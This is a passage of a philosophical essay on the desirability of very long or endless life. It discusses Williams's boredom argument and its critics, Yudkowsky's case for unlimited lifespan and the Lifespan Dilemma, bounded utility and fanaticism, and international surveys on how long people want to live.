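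Fischer describes a comfortable life with good meals, beautiful music and, once a month, great sex. He grants that it lacks much of what people care about, including love, friendship and achievement, but finds it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer it to death. He is probably right that many people would carry on with such a life for a very long time. That matters here because the step premise requires only that they want the next day, not that their lives be meaningful.

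Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also argue that a person's projects need not run out. New diseases appear as researchers cure old ones, and by the time someone had read every interesting novel on a list, people would have written more. They suspect that philosophers on Williams's side picture a person's projects as the books in a large but finite library. Shelly Kagan, one of these philosophers, accepts that there would always be paintings a person had not seen, but he thinks that after billions of great works, the unseen ones would no longer be new in a way that could engage anyone. Gorman thinks the library is a good comparison as long as each person has their own, stocked according to their character. The question is then whether any book in it is infinitely long and still exciting enough to hold their attention.

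Forgetting might help too. Christopher Belshaw points out that his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the earlier performances. Someone might enjoy learning the piano again after a break of a thousand years. Gorman replies that an astute immortal would realize she had probably learned it before, and that some people would find relearning it too futile to interest them.

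If Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin are right, a person need not reach an age at which they stop wanting more life. The step premise could then hold forever, at least for someone in good circumstances, but it doesn't follow that it will. A researcher with an endless supply of diseases to cure may still lose interest in curing them. Mikel Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side in this debate has firm grounds for its claims.

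### Whether it depends on the person

Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote with approval, thinks that some people find almost everything interesting and others are content with very little. An extended life might be undesirable only for people in poor circumstances, or for those who have limited interests and bore easily.

Gorman also concludes that the answer depends on a person's psychology, and describes two desires that might never run out. A painter who wants to outdo her best picture can succeed and then want to outdo the new one. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will find new opportunities as the world changes. Gorman is more doubtful about a musician who has mastered every instrument and keeps inventing new ones to master, because a new instrument, such as a trumpet with a slightly longer bell, may not be interesting enough to learn.

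On this view the step premise is true of some people and false of others, and nobody can tell which group they belong to. Gorman argues that knowing a desire is inexhaustible would require living far longer than anyone has. Defenders of immortality are often confident that their own interests would last. Gorman cites a report by the philosopher Larry Temkin that Frances Kamm never tired of art museums, nor Derek Parfit of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Decades of such enjoyment are good evidence about the next decade. But at seventy, a painter whose interest will last four hundred years may look exactly like one whose interest will last forever. A learner with only their records up to that age would have to make the same prediction for both.

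Gorman uses this uncertainty to argue for caution about an elixir of immortality. Suppose a mortal life is worth 100, an endless life of absorbing projects is worth infinity, and an endless life of boredom is worth minus infinity. If the elixir could lead to either endless life, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined and so cannot be compared with the 100 from a mortal life. Pereira and Timmerman object that refusing the elixir is just as risky, because it could mean missing an infinite good. They conclude that people are at least permitted to take it.

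The minus infinity assumes that a bored immortal cannot choose to die. If she can, as Nagel's chooser can, the worst outcome is a finite period of boredom before she does. That makes it much more reasonable for her to accept a long extension without knowing what she will want by the end. It also makes her acceptance weaker evidence that she wants to live forever, since she may be counting on being able to die later.

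### Whether valuing things requires a limited life

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler sympathizes with Williams but gives a different reason for thinking that people need to die. In a post for the technology ethics institute IEET, John Danaher explains Scheffler's view that running out of desires, if it happened, would not be a problem with immortality as such, because it could also happen to someone who lived for ten thousand years and then died. Scheffler's own argument is about lives that cannot end. In the 3:16am interview *death afterlife justice and value*, he says that being "subject to extreme temporal scarcity" shapes people's values and relationships. For example, choosing a career matters partly because nobody has time for all the others.

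In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that fearing death is reasonable, but that people could not stay confident that their activities are worthwhile if they never died. If he is right, Moore's combination of attitudes could be reasonable as well as consistent, because a person could have good reason both to avoid death every week and not to want immortality.

Scheffler's argument does not rule out a very long life in which death remains possible. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish a truly immortal person, whom nothing could kill, from a medically immortal one, who cannot die of natural causes but could still die in an accident. If accidents killed one in 2,000 medically immortal people each year, they would live about 2,000 years on average and could never safely assume they would have another chance to do something. If their memories also faded and new projects kept appearing,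 such a life would avoid most of the objections to immortality. It is less clear that it would satisfy Scheffler, because he says that *extreme* scarcity shaped our values, and 2,000 years is about twenty-five times a normal lifespan.

Nagel's chooser has even less reason to hurry, because he will die only if he chooses to. His time isn't scarce, since he can always have another week. If Scheffler is right, the chooser might lose confidence in his reasons for wanting that week once he realizes this, even if he still had plenty to do. We can't learn from a record of past days whether this would happen, because the people who lived those days expected to die eventually.

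### Dying too late

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, finds Williams's argument persuasive without disputing the objection that people might never run out of things to live for. In his view, the argument requires only the weaker claims that running out is conceivable and that anyone who did run out would have died too late. These claims are enough to defeat a proof like Harry's, but they don't show that anyone is likely to run out, so they give a healthy seventy-year-old little reason to refuse another year.

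Someone with Nagel's weekly choice can stop as soon as they no longer want to live, but they might still die too late, because losing every categorical desire is different from acquiring a desire to die. Elina was already cold and indifferent when she spent the night with Prus to get the formula. Someone in her condition would still get hungry, dislike pain and dread the last five minutes, and that might be enough for her to choose another week. An observer would see her eat breakfast, take her medicine and accept the extension, just as she did when she had something to live for.

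## Yudkowsky's case for life without an upper bound, and the Lifespan Dilemma

Williams argued from how centuries of life would affect a person's desires, which nobody has been able to observe. Yudkowsky defended unlimited life without predicting anyone's desires. His essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007) begins with two easy cases. In one, an unconscious six-year-old girl is lying on a railroad track. In the other, a 45-year-old man has a nonfatal illness that will make his life much worse. Yudkowsky would save the girl and cure the man, and he tells readers that neither case is a trick question.

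He thinks both answers follow from one rule: "Life is good, death is bad; health is good, sickness is bad." The rule has no age limit, so it also covers a person of 95 who is dying of old age and a person of 120 who is starting to feel unwell. Anyone who thinks it stops applying at some age has to add an exception. Yudkowsky asks at exactly what age life would turn from good to bad, and why. He sees no good answer, and concludes that a healthy life of any length is desirable if physics allows it, even one of a million years. He describes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging, as ordinary humanism without the exceptions.

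### An argument from simplicity

When Yudkowsky calls his rule simpler, he means it takes fewer bits to write down. The exception "unless the person is older than 150" needs extra words and a number. The number alone takes ten bits if it can be any age from 0 to 1,023, because there are 1,024 (2^10) possible ages. He writes that an upper bound "would be a special case, and that would be inelegant".

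Yudkowsky's argument differs from Harry's, which follows one person forward a day at a time and needs a step from each day to the next. Yudkowsky starts with two people of different ages, looks for the shortest rule that covers them, and applies it directly to a life of a million years. Like enumerative induction, his argument goes from cases he has judged to cases he has not, but it doesn't rely on the number of cases. A thousand more rescued children would hardly strengthen it, since the rule that covers them would be no shorter.

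Yudkowsky also differs from Harry in concluding that a long life is good and that others should save it, rather than that he himself wants to live forever. A learner that accepted the whole essay would still need another premise, connecting what is good for Marta with what she prefers, to know whether she wants to reach a thousand. And because Yudkowsky says yes to every particular length, his essay supports every finite life but leaves open whether an endless one would be good, as the repaired version of Nagel's argument did.

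### Other short rules

Simplicity can decide between two rules only if both fit the cases. Yudkowsky compares his rule with only one rival, the same rule with an age limit, but other rules fit just as well. Under the rule "Give people the help they would want," a passerby should still save the girl and a doctor should still cure the man. This rule is about as short as Yudkowsky's and also has no age limit, but it would allow Dumbledore to decline to live to 200. The two rules agree about nearly every actual rescue because people in danger usually want to be saved.

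Another rival to Yudkowsky's rule makes the value of life depend on its quality. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, since he asks only about *healthy* lifespans and lists happiness, fun, laughter, challenge and learning among the things that are good. Without some such condition, his rule would require doctors to prolong an agony that nothing could relieve. But if life is good because it contains fun and learning, the rule recommends a ten-thousandth year only if that year would contain them too. Elina Makropulos was in perfect health but had lost all these goods. That loss is enough to explain why more life would have done her no good, without appealing to the fact that she was over three hundred years old.

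The missing cut-off proves less than Yudkowsky suggests. Warming a cold bath improves it up to about 40°C and then makes it worse. Nobody needs a special rule for 40°C, and few bathers could say exactly where the improvement stops. The value of an extra year of life could change in the same way. Suppose that a further year at age *a* is worth 1 − *a*/500. It is worth 0.81 at 95 and 0.76 at 120, reaches zero at 500 and is negative after that. The same formula applies at every age, and the sign changes only because a sloping line eventually crosses zero. The formula takes more bits than "life is good", because it has to specify the 500, but it doesn't need a list of exceptions.

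Yudkowsky's question is a challenge for someone who would cure a patient of 100 but refuse to cure an equally healthy and eager patient of 150, because that person needs a reason other than age. The essay also makes a tighter argument about intelligence. A boy with an IQ of 120 is at risk of falling to 110, and his sister, who has an IQ of 110, could rise to 120. Yudkowsky argues that if preventing his loss is good, so is bringing about her gain, because both choices compare the same two states.

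The same test works for lifespans. Anyone who would object to a drug that cut a healthy life from 200 years to 150 should welcome one that extended it from 150 to 200. Many people who say they don't want to live to 200 might fail this test, which would suggest that they were only attached to the lifespan they expect. Dumbledore would pass it, since he thinks 200 years would be too much and presumably wouldn't mind the cut.

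Even if Yudkowsky is right that more healthy life is always better, his rule doesn't determine how much better. The millionth year could be worth as much as the first, or only a tiny fraction as much. This doesn't matter if extra years require no sacrifice, but it matters a great deal once they carry a risk.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Two years after the essay, Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) described a problem for people who share his view. Someone has a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour and an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Omega, a being with immense powers who appears in many LessWrong thought experiments, offers to replace that lifespan with 10 to the power of itself, or 10^(10^(10^10)) years, for one penny. Accepting also multiplies the chance of living that long by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80 percent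 to 79.99992 percent.

This looks like a good deal to anyone who loves life without limit. That holds even if utility rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, because the logarithm goes from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Omega then offers to do the same again for free, and again after that.

After *n* deals, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999^*n*. It falls slowly at first. After 10,000 deals it is still 79.2 percent, and it takes about 693,000 deals to reach 40 percent. The number of deals that brings it down to 1 in 10^1000 follows from taking natural logarithms:

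*n* = (1000 × ln 10 + ln 0.8) ÷ (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2302.36195 ÷ 0.0000010000005 ≈ 2,302,360,798

Each deal adds one more ten to a tower of exponents that started three tens high. The prize is now a lifespan written as a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, but the buyer will almost certainly die within the hour. Omega then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. Most people would pay, and would then have the gamble they started with and two cents less.

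Yudkowsky credits the argument to Wei Dai, a fellow contributor to LessWrong. Dai pointed out that if utility rises without limit as life gets longer, a person must be willing to swap an 80 percent chance of a very long life for a near-zero chance of a sufficiently longer one. Dai thought this showed that utility has a limit. Yudkowsky added the sequence of small deals, which makes the conclusion harder to avoid. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse a particular deal along the way or have circular preferences like the self-torturer's. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him.

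Philosophers have since studied the same structure with smaller numbers. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God hands a dying person a ticket for one more happy year. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. If the person made a mistake, it was in trading too many times. They could have stopped at ten billion years with a chance above 99 percent (*Tiny probabilities of great value*, utilitarianism.net).

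Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory prefers a chance of a prize to any certain good, however tiny the chance, as long as the prize is large enough. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse a slightly lower probability of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. The self-torturer's preferences are an example of non-transitivity.

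### A utility function that levels off

Someone who maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of a life by the chance of getting it. Suppose she has a chance *p* of living *L* years and otherwise dies within the hour, which counts as zero. Omega offers her instead a chance of 0.999999 × *p* of living *M* years. She accepts if 0.999999 × *U*(*M*) is greater than *U*(*L*), because *p* cancels. If her utility is unbounded, Omega can always find an *M* large enough for her to accept, but if it is bounded, meaning it may keep rising but never passes a fixed ceiling, repeated trades eventually bring her to an *L* for which no *M* is large enough.

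One bounded function is *U*(*L*) = 1 − exp(−*L*/1000), with *L* in years. It gives a life of 80 years a utility of about 0.077, one of 1,000 years 0.632 and one of 10,000 years 0.99995. Each extra day adds some utility, but less than the day before, and the total never reaches 1. The first day adds about 2.7 millionths, and a day after ten thousand years adds about a tenth of a billionth.

A person with this function refuses every deal of Omega's kind once her utility is within a millionth of the ceiling. That happens when exp(−*L*/1000) is at most 0.000001, which means *L* is at least 1000 × ln(1,000,000), or about 13,800 years. With only 5,000 years in prospect, she would give up a millionth of her chance for a much longer life. If she started with 10^(10^10) years, as Yudkowsky's buyer does, she would refuse the first deal. Yet she agrees with Yudkowsky that a longer life is always better,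 and she would take one more day from Omega if it came at no risk.

The next table compares her with three other people. Each can have 80 years for certain, or gamble on a longer life and die at once if the gamble fails. The figures show roughly how high the chance of winning must be before they gamble.

| Utility of *L* years | To win 1,000 years | To win 10,000 years | To win any finite number of years they name |
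|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 8% | 0.8% | any chance above zero |
| ln(1 + *L*) | 64% | 48% | any chance above zero |
| 1 − exp(−*L*/1000) | 12% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 − exp(−*L*/50) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All four prefer a longer life to a shorter one at every length and would accept Marta's treatment on every birthday, but they disagree enormously about risk. "One more day is always better" only ranks lives by length. How much risk a longer life is worth depends on how much more valuable it is than a shorter one, which the ranking doesn't determine. A ceiling on value doesn't always make people cautious, either. The third person has one and would still give up a guaranteed 80 years for an 8 percent chance of 10,000.

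A learner could try to find out which function fits Marta by watching which risks she takes, such as whether she accepts a dangerous operation that might add twenty years. This would quickly distinguish the first person in the table from the fourth, but hardly from the third. To give up a certain 40 years for a chance of 80, the first person needs a chance above 50 percent and the third needs one above 51 percent. No realistic record of medical decisions would reveal so small a difference, but the difference grows with the lifespans at stake, until one of them accepts all of Omega's deals and the other accepts none.

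### Accepting the gamble

One reader of Yudkowsky's post would accept every deal and found the final gamble perfectly reasonable. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) gives the fullest defense of such choices. Fanaticism, in this literature, is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Wilkinson builds a sequence like Yudkowsky's, in which each step also multiplies the probability of success by 0.999999, but the prize is the number of strangers saved. If each gamble is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, then a minuscule chance of saving enough people is better than saving one for certain.

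Wilkinson argues that people should not trust their revulsion at this result, because they handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another, many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust an intuition that a 1 percent chance can be ignored, but weaker reasons to distrust the intuition that a chance of 1 in 10^1000 is not worth dying for.

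A common defense of maximizing expected value is that it gives the best results over many repetitions, but a person lives only once and may never get the average result. Wilkinson thinks this objection is weak in morality, where many people make separate choices and some of the long shots succeed. But he grants that it looks like a good reason to reject fanatical gambles with one's own life, such as those Omega offers.

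Accepting the gamble has other bad consequences besides almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of living forever, however small, to any guaranteed finite number of years, because she would already accept the same small chance of some long finite life, and living forever is better than that. So she would have to give up a guaranteed thousand healthy years for a stranger's supposed elixir of immortality, unless she was completely sure it couldn't work. The argument assumes that an endless life is better than every finite one, which people who think a life needs an ending would deny.

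*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses a version of this called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. If the victim doubts him, the stranger can offer more days. If utility is unbounded, some number of days will always be large enough to make the expected utility of paying positive.

Yudkowsky partly answers comparisons with Pascal, who argued that a chance of heaven outweighs any earthly cost. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, he writes that the trouble with Pascal's argument was the tiny probability of the prize, not its size, along with equally tiny chances that some other god would punish the same choice. He thinks that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, has a substantial chance of working, so its supporters are not relying on a tiny probability.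 That is a fair defense of trying to live much longer, but it doesn't help with the Lifespan Dilemma, because Omega starts with a probability of 80 percent and reaches a tiny one through steps that each look sensible.

Unbounded utility also causes problems with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes. The best known is the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Whatever the outcome, the gamble's owner would prefer to swap her winnings for a new ticket. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a 50% chance of getting the gamble has the same infinite expected value as the gamble itself. It describes a repair that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that the 50% chance is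 worth half as much. This repair gives up continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022) proved a more general result, that three conditions cannot all hold. The first is that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. The second is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The third is that improving every part of a mixture of gambles improves the mixture, even when it has infinitely many parts. Christiano thinks the second condition is the easiest to give up, but adds that it is a claim about what people want, and that it isn't clear they can drop a desire because it is awkward. In a comment on his own post, he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "The utility function is not up for grabs". Others would keep the desire and give up the third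 condition, since any gamble a real person faces may have only finitely many outcomes. That would not remove the Lifespan Dilemma, which needs only a finite number of deals.

In a reply to *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Dai questioned the idea that makes the deals so attractive, which is that life should be valued with no discounting at all. He suggested that Yudkowsky had learned about scope insensitivity, people's tendency to feel much the same about a small number and a vast one, and had then jumped to the opposite extreme. Dai thought the truth might lie in between, and even if it lay at the extreme, he didn't see how that could be obvious.

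He had given an example of the difficulty in another 2009 post, which *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity* quotes. Most people would not pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, nor would they pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. The first pattern looks like boredom, and the second looks like a failure to multiply the value of one life by the number of lives. Extra centuries for one person could resemble either case, so a utility function that flattens as lifespan grows could describe what the person values, as with the films, or a mistake, as with the strangers.

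### Living with a ceiling

Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply that utility is bounded. Someone with unbounded utility therefore has to reject at least one of the principles usually cited for maximizing expected utility, which makes a ceiling look less like an ad hoc way to escape Omega. Beckstead and Thomas cite Williams's essay on Elina Makropulos as a classic statement of the view that extra years have bounded value. They are skeptical of that view, but someone who shares it has a reason unrelated to gambling to expect a ceiling.

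Beckstead and Thomas's main example against ceilings on value uses a fair coin. If it lands heads, option A gives a person ten billion years of happy life, and option B gives 10^80 years. If it lands tails, A gives an hour of misery, and B gives an hour and one second. If ten billion years already bring the person extremely close to the ceiling, the extra years are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so she should choose A. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausibly cautious, and most people who enjoy life would probably agree.

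The function 1 − exp(−*L*/1000) has a similar consequence if *L* counts a person's whole life. For someone who has already lived 20,000 years, another thousand adds about 1.3 billionths of a unit, the same amount as the first 41 seconds of life. If pain and other goods keep their usual weight, she should turn down a healthy millennium to avoid a very slight discomfort. A constant larger than 1,000 would only delay this result.

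Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds that a ceiling on utility doesn't reliably keep people from being swayed by tiny probabilities. Most real choices involve small *changes* in middling probabilities, as when a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Someone who maximizes bounded utility can still give up a sure benefit for a very small change of this kind if the outcomes are extreme enough. If her best and worst outcomes both lie near the limits of her scale, a sure improvement to each adds almost no utility, and a slight shift in probability from the worst to the best can easily outweigh it.

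Some readers of Yudkowsky's post wanted utility to grow more slowly but without a ceiling. One proposed a function that undoes whatever operation Omega uses to make its numbers large. Suppose that a person's utility equals the number of tens in the tower. Going from *h* tens to *h* + 1 is then worth losing a millionth of her chance of survival only while *h* is below 999,999, so she would stop after about a million deals, with roughly a 29 percent chance of survival. But Omega can switch to a faster-growing operation. In a later offer, it replaces a tower of ten tens with a tower whose *height* is the value of the first, for an even smaller cut in probability, and her utility jumps. She could flatten her function again, but then her values would depend on what Omega offered her.

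### Stopping somewhere

The remaining reply is to refuse some deal without claiming that it is special. One commenter argued that the brain says yes or no to each offer without following a consistent function, so people have to draw arbitrary lines. Another would stop at about 79 percent, after some 12,600 deals. A critic asked why not stop slightly lower, since one more deal would bring so much extra life. The answer was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary somewhere.

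That is a reasonable claim about taste, and Eve was in a similar position with her apple, since she could always have chosen a larger finite number of pieces. But stopping at 79 percent conflicts with expected utility. The current probability cancels out of each deal, so its fall to 79 percent can't make the next deal bad. The person who stops there cares about the total risk she has run since the start. Many people think this way, and it would keep them alive, but a utility function over lifespans cannot represent it.

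A more systematic version of the reply, suggested by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. This would rule out the final gamble, but it would make one step in the sequence absurdly important. If the threshold were one in a million, a person should prefer one extra year at a probability just above it to 10^80 years at a probability just below it. According to Kosonen, people who discount small probabilities can also be money pumped, which means they accept a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss, much as Omega's customer ends up two cents poorer.

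Tarsney suggests that people may not need a preference in every case. He compares a certain 100 years of good life with a gamble that offers a one-in-10^100 chance of something better and instant death otherwise. Most people feel that no prize could justify the gamble. But he proves that a rule requiring them to refuse all gambles of this general kind conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. He recommends allowing incomplete preferences, so that a person can prefer neither option without regarding the two as equal. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A learner that had to fit a utility function to Marta would therefore attribute a preference about Omega's deals to her even if she had none.

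In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) thinks that simplicity, which Yudkowsky's first argument relied on, matters in a moral theory but does not have unlimited weight. A theory may include an exception for extreme cases when the simple version clashes badly enough with people's intuitions. Scientists similarly accept a more complicated curve if it fits the data much better. By that standard, an upper bound on the value of life would be inelegant, as Yudkowsky says, but might still be correct.

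## What people say about living to 120, to 1,000 or forever

Philosophers have mostly judged very long lives by whether they themselves would want one. Pollsters have asked thousands of other people, and the answers vary greatly depending on the question.

In May 2026, pollsters asked 1,000 American adults to consider "both quality and quantity of life" and choose the ideal age to die. According to Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026), 44.6 percent chose 90 or older and 23.1 percent chose 85 to 89. The highest option was "90 or older", so the results don't distinguish people who wanted to live to 92 from people who wanted to live to 900.

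### Naming an age and accepting a treatment

An older survey, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), asked a national sample of American adults by telephone about much longer lives. It began with an open question: "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time. Only 9 percent named an age above 100.

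Later in the interview, they told 2,012 people that new treatments might slow aging and let the average person live "decades longer, to at least 120 years old". They then asked whether "you, personally, would want these medical treatments". This time 38 percent said yes and 56 percent said no.

At least a fifth of the sample must have named an age of 100 or less and then, a few minutes later, accepted treatments for living to 120 or beyond. Only 9 percent had named an age above 100, and another 9 percent had named no age. The people whose answers differed probably pictured ordinary old age when answering the first question, while the second offered slower aging. Some may have wanted the slower aging more than the extra decades.

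Older people tend to name a higher ideal lifespan than younger people, but are less likely to want treatments that extend life. In Verasight's poll, 50.3 percent of adults aged 65 and over said the ideal age to live to was 90 or older, compared with 36.3 percent of those under 30. In Pew's survey, the median ideal age was 85 among respondents under 30 and higher among older people. But when Pew asked about life-extending treatments, 42 percent of adults under 50 wanted them, compared with 34 percent of those aged 50 and over.

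A 25-year-old who names 85 is choosing a death sixty years away, but an 84-year-old who names 85 is choosing one about a year away. People may therefore raise their preferred age as they get close to it, as the step premise would predict. In *Elders' Attitudes toward Extending the Healthy Life Span* (2011), the psychologist Victor Cicirelli reported a similar pattern among 109 Americans aged 60 to 99. He asked how many more years they would like if they knew they could stay healthy, and added the answer to their current age. The totals rose with age, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation would have been 1 if everyone had wanted ten more years, whatever their age.

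Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a 90-year-old cannot ask to die at 85. These surveys also compare different people at different ages, so researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several decades to find out whether the age they want to live to changes.

### Oneself and other people

Pew also asked whether most people would want the treatments, and 68 percent of Americans said yes, even though most said they would not want the treatments themselves. Either the 68 percent were wrong about other people, or many respondents misreported their own wishes.

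Embarrassment may lead some people to misreport what they want. Australians in interviews and focus groups at the University of Queensland (2006) described wanting a much longer life as "greedy" or "selfish". People who feel that way might deny wanting it themselves but readily assume that others do. People may also simply overestimate how popular new technology is. An AI system would conclude that most Americans want to reach 120 if it learned from their predictions about each other, but that most do not if it learned from what they say about themselves.

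### Guaranteeing health

Pew's question did not promise that people would be healthy at 120. To test how much such a promise matters, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 Americans whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When promised that only their mind or only their body would stay young, 65.3 percent chose 85. When promised that both would, only about 20 percent chose 85, and 42 percent wanted to live indefinitely.

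The same people answered under all three conditions, so the contrast may have encouraged them to change their answers. The survey also offered no option between 85 and 120, so someone who wanted to reach 100 had to choose one or the other. In a second survey of 1,500 people, 74.4 percent wanted to live to 120 or longer with guaranteed health, and 57.4 percent did without that guarantee. That is a substantial effect, but much smaller than in the first survey.

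In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, "If you could choose how long you lived, how long would that be?" The question had two versions. In one, people were to assume they would "continue to age at a normal rate". The other began, "Now imagine there was a magic pill of eternal youth." Both versions allowed "forever" as an answer.

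With normal aging, the median answer was 90. With the pill, it was 120, and 29.3 percent wrote "forever". The researchers then repeated the questions in 27 countries, with 5,650 people in the final sample. This table gives the median answers, in years, from five of the countries that took part in both surveys.

| Country | Normal aging, first survey | Normal aging, second survey | Eternal youth, first survey | Eternal youth, second survey |
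|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 90 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| China | 90 | 90 | 199.5 | 120 |
| Japan | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Peru | 85 | 88.5 | 150 | 500 |
| United States | 95 | 95 | 150 | 250 |

The answers about normal aging hardly changed between the surveys, but some of those about eternal youth changed enormously. The samples were fairly small, around two to three hundred people per country. Also, when some people write 100 and others write "forever", a few more of either can move the median by centuries. Even so, a learner could rely on the Peruvian figure for normal aging far more than on the one for eternal youth.

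Individuals also seem to be less consistent about very long lives. Cicirelli questioned people twice, six months apart. Their preferred ages correlated at 0.80 between the two occasions, but their attitudes to living well beyond 120 correlated at 0.58, and their attitudes to living forever at 0.61.

Guaranteed health doesn't have the same effect everywhere. In 2024, interviewers went door to door in Singapore and asked 2,003 adults how long they would want to live if they could keep their "optimal physical and mental health forever" (*Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026). About 65 percent chose an age between 60 and 90, and about 8 percent wanted to live beyond 120.

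Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture explains the contrast with Donner's Americans. Hornsey and colleagues did find shorter ideal lives in countries with strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist traditions, where the median with eternal youth was 100, compared with 150 elsewhere. But culture can't explain why Rosenthal's respondents differ from the 196 people Hornsey and colleagues surveyed in the same city, Singapore. The median in Hornsey's Singapore sample was 100 with eternal youth, so at least half wanted to reach 100, whereas no more than about 35 percent of Rosenthal's respondents wanted to live past 90.

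The wording might explain the difference. "Optimal health" at 90 could mean being in good shape for a 90-year-old, which is less attractive than eternal youth. The answer options may also have mattered, because people often take the middle of a list as a sign of what is normal. Donner's lowest option was 85, while Rosenthal's respondents could choose "not more than 60 years".

### Longer, but not forever

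Many people polled share Dumbledore's view and want to live longer than they can expect to, but not forever. In Donner's first survey, about 37 percent said that if they could keep both mind and body young, they would want to live to 120 or 150 but not indefinitely. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* describes a YouGov poll of around 1,200 people who were not promised perfect health. In that poll, 42 percent wanted to live longer than normal "but not forever", 19 percent wanted to live forever, and 23 percent wanted no more than a normal lifespan.

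By their own account, most people in the YouGov poll who wanted a longer life did not want an endless one, so inferring a wish for endless life from their wish for extra decades would be wrong about them. Their answers do not refute the step premise, though, because a man who says today that 150 years would be enough might still want another year when he reaches 149.

When people are offered a particular way of living forever, most still don't accept it. Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, surveyed 593 young adults, 272 people in early old age and 46 who were older still. According to Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill*, 33 percent would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42 percent would not, and 25 percent were unsure. More would consider it if they could stay at a younger age. For an 80-year-old, staying 80 forever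 is much worse than staying 25 forever, so a refusal may have more to do with the age on offer than with living forever.

Cicirelli measured the same people's attitudes to a much longer life and to living forever. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral, the average scores were both negative, at 2.51 for a much longer life and 2.25 for living forever. Still, 20 of the 109 people were at least slightly in favor of living forever.

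None of these surveys tested whether people would answer differently if they could change their minds later. This omission is serious because some people who refuse "forever" might refuse Moore's elixir but accept Nagel's weekly choice.

### Why people say no

Partridge and colleagues telephoned 605 Australians for *Ethical, social, and personal implications of extended human lifespan* (2009) and asked them to describe the benefits and drawbacks of life extension in their own words. Interviewers told them about a pill that would slow aging and delay the illnesses that come with it. According to the University of Queensland (2009), 63 percent saw some benefit for themselves, most often more time with family, but 80 percent saw at least one drawback. The most common drawbacks were a longer period of poor health (34 percent), the cost of living longer (16 percent) and outliving family and friends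 (12 percent).

Many people worried about poor health even though the pill was supposed to delay it. They may have missed that part of the description or not believed it. Expectations of ordinary old age also seem to matter. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Long Do You Want to Live?* describes a survey of more than 1,600 young and middle-aged Americans, over one in six of whom would prefer to die before 80. Respondents' preferences were related to what they expected old age to be like.

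*How Do People Feel about Life Extension?* (2010) reports that only 5 percent of the Australians mentioned boredom, the reason Williams considered most important. This doesn't refute Williams, since people may not foresee what would bore them after 300 years of life, but most refusals can't be counted as support for his argument.

Boredom is an objection to the length of life itself, because Williams thought that even people with perfect health and good company would eventually get bored. Frailty, poverty and loneliness are objections to the conditions of a longer life, and an offer of better conditions could remove them. The Australians interviewed in 2006 often gave a qualified yes and asked whether their loved ones would live longer too. They saw a much longer life alone and one shared with their families as different prospects, so a single answer about "living to 150" would not capture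 their views on both.

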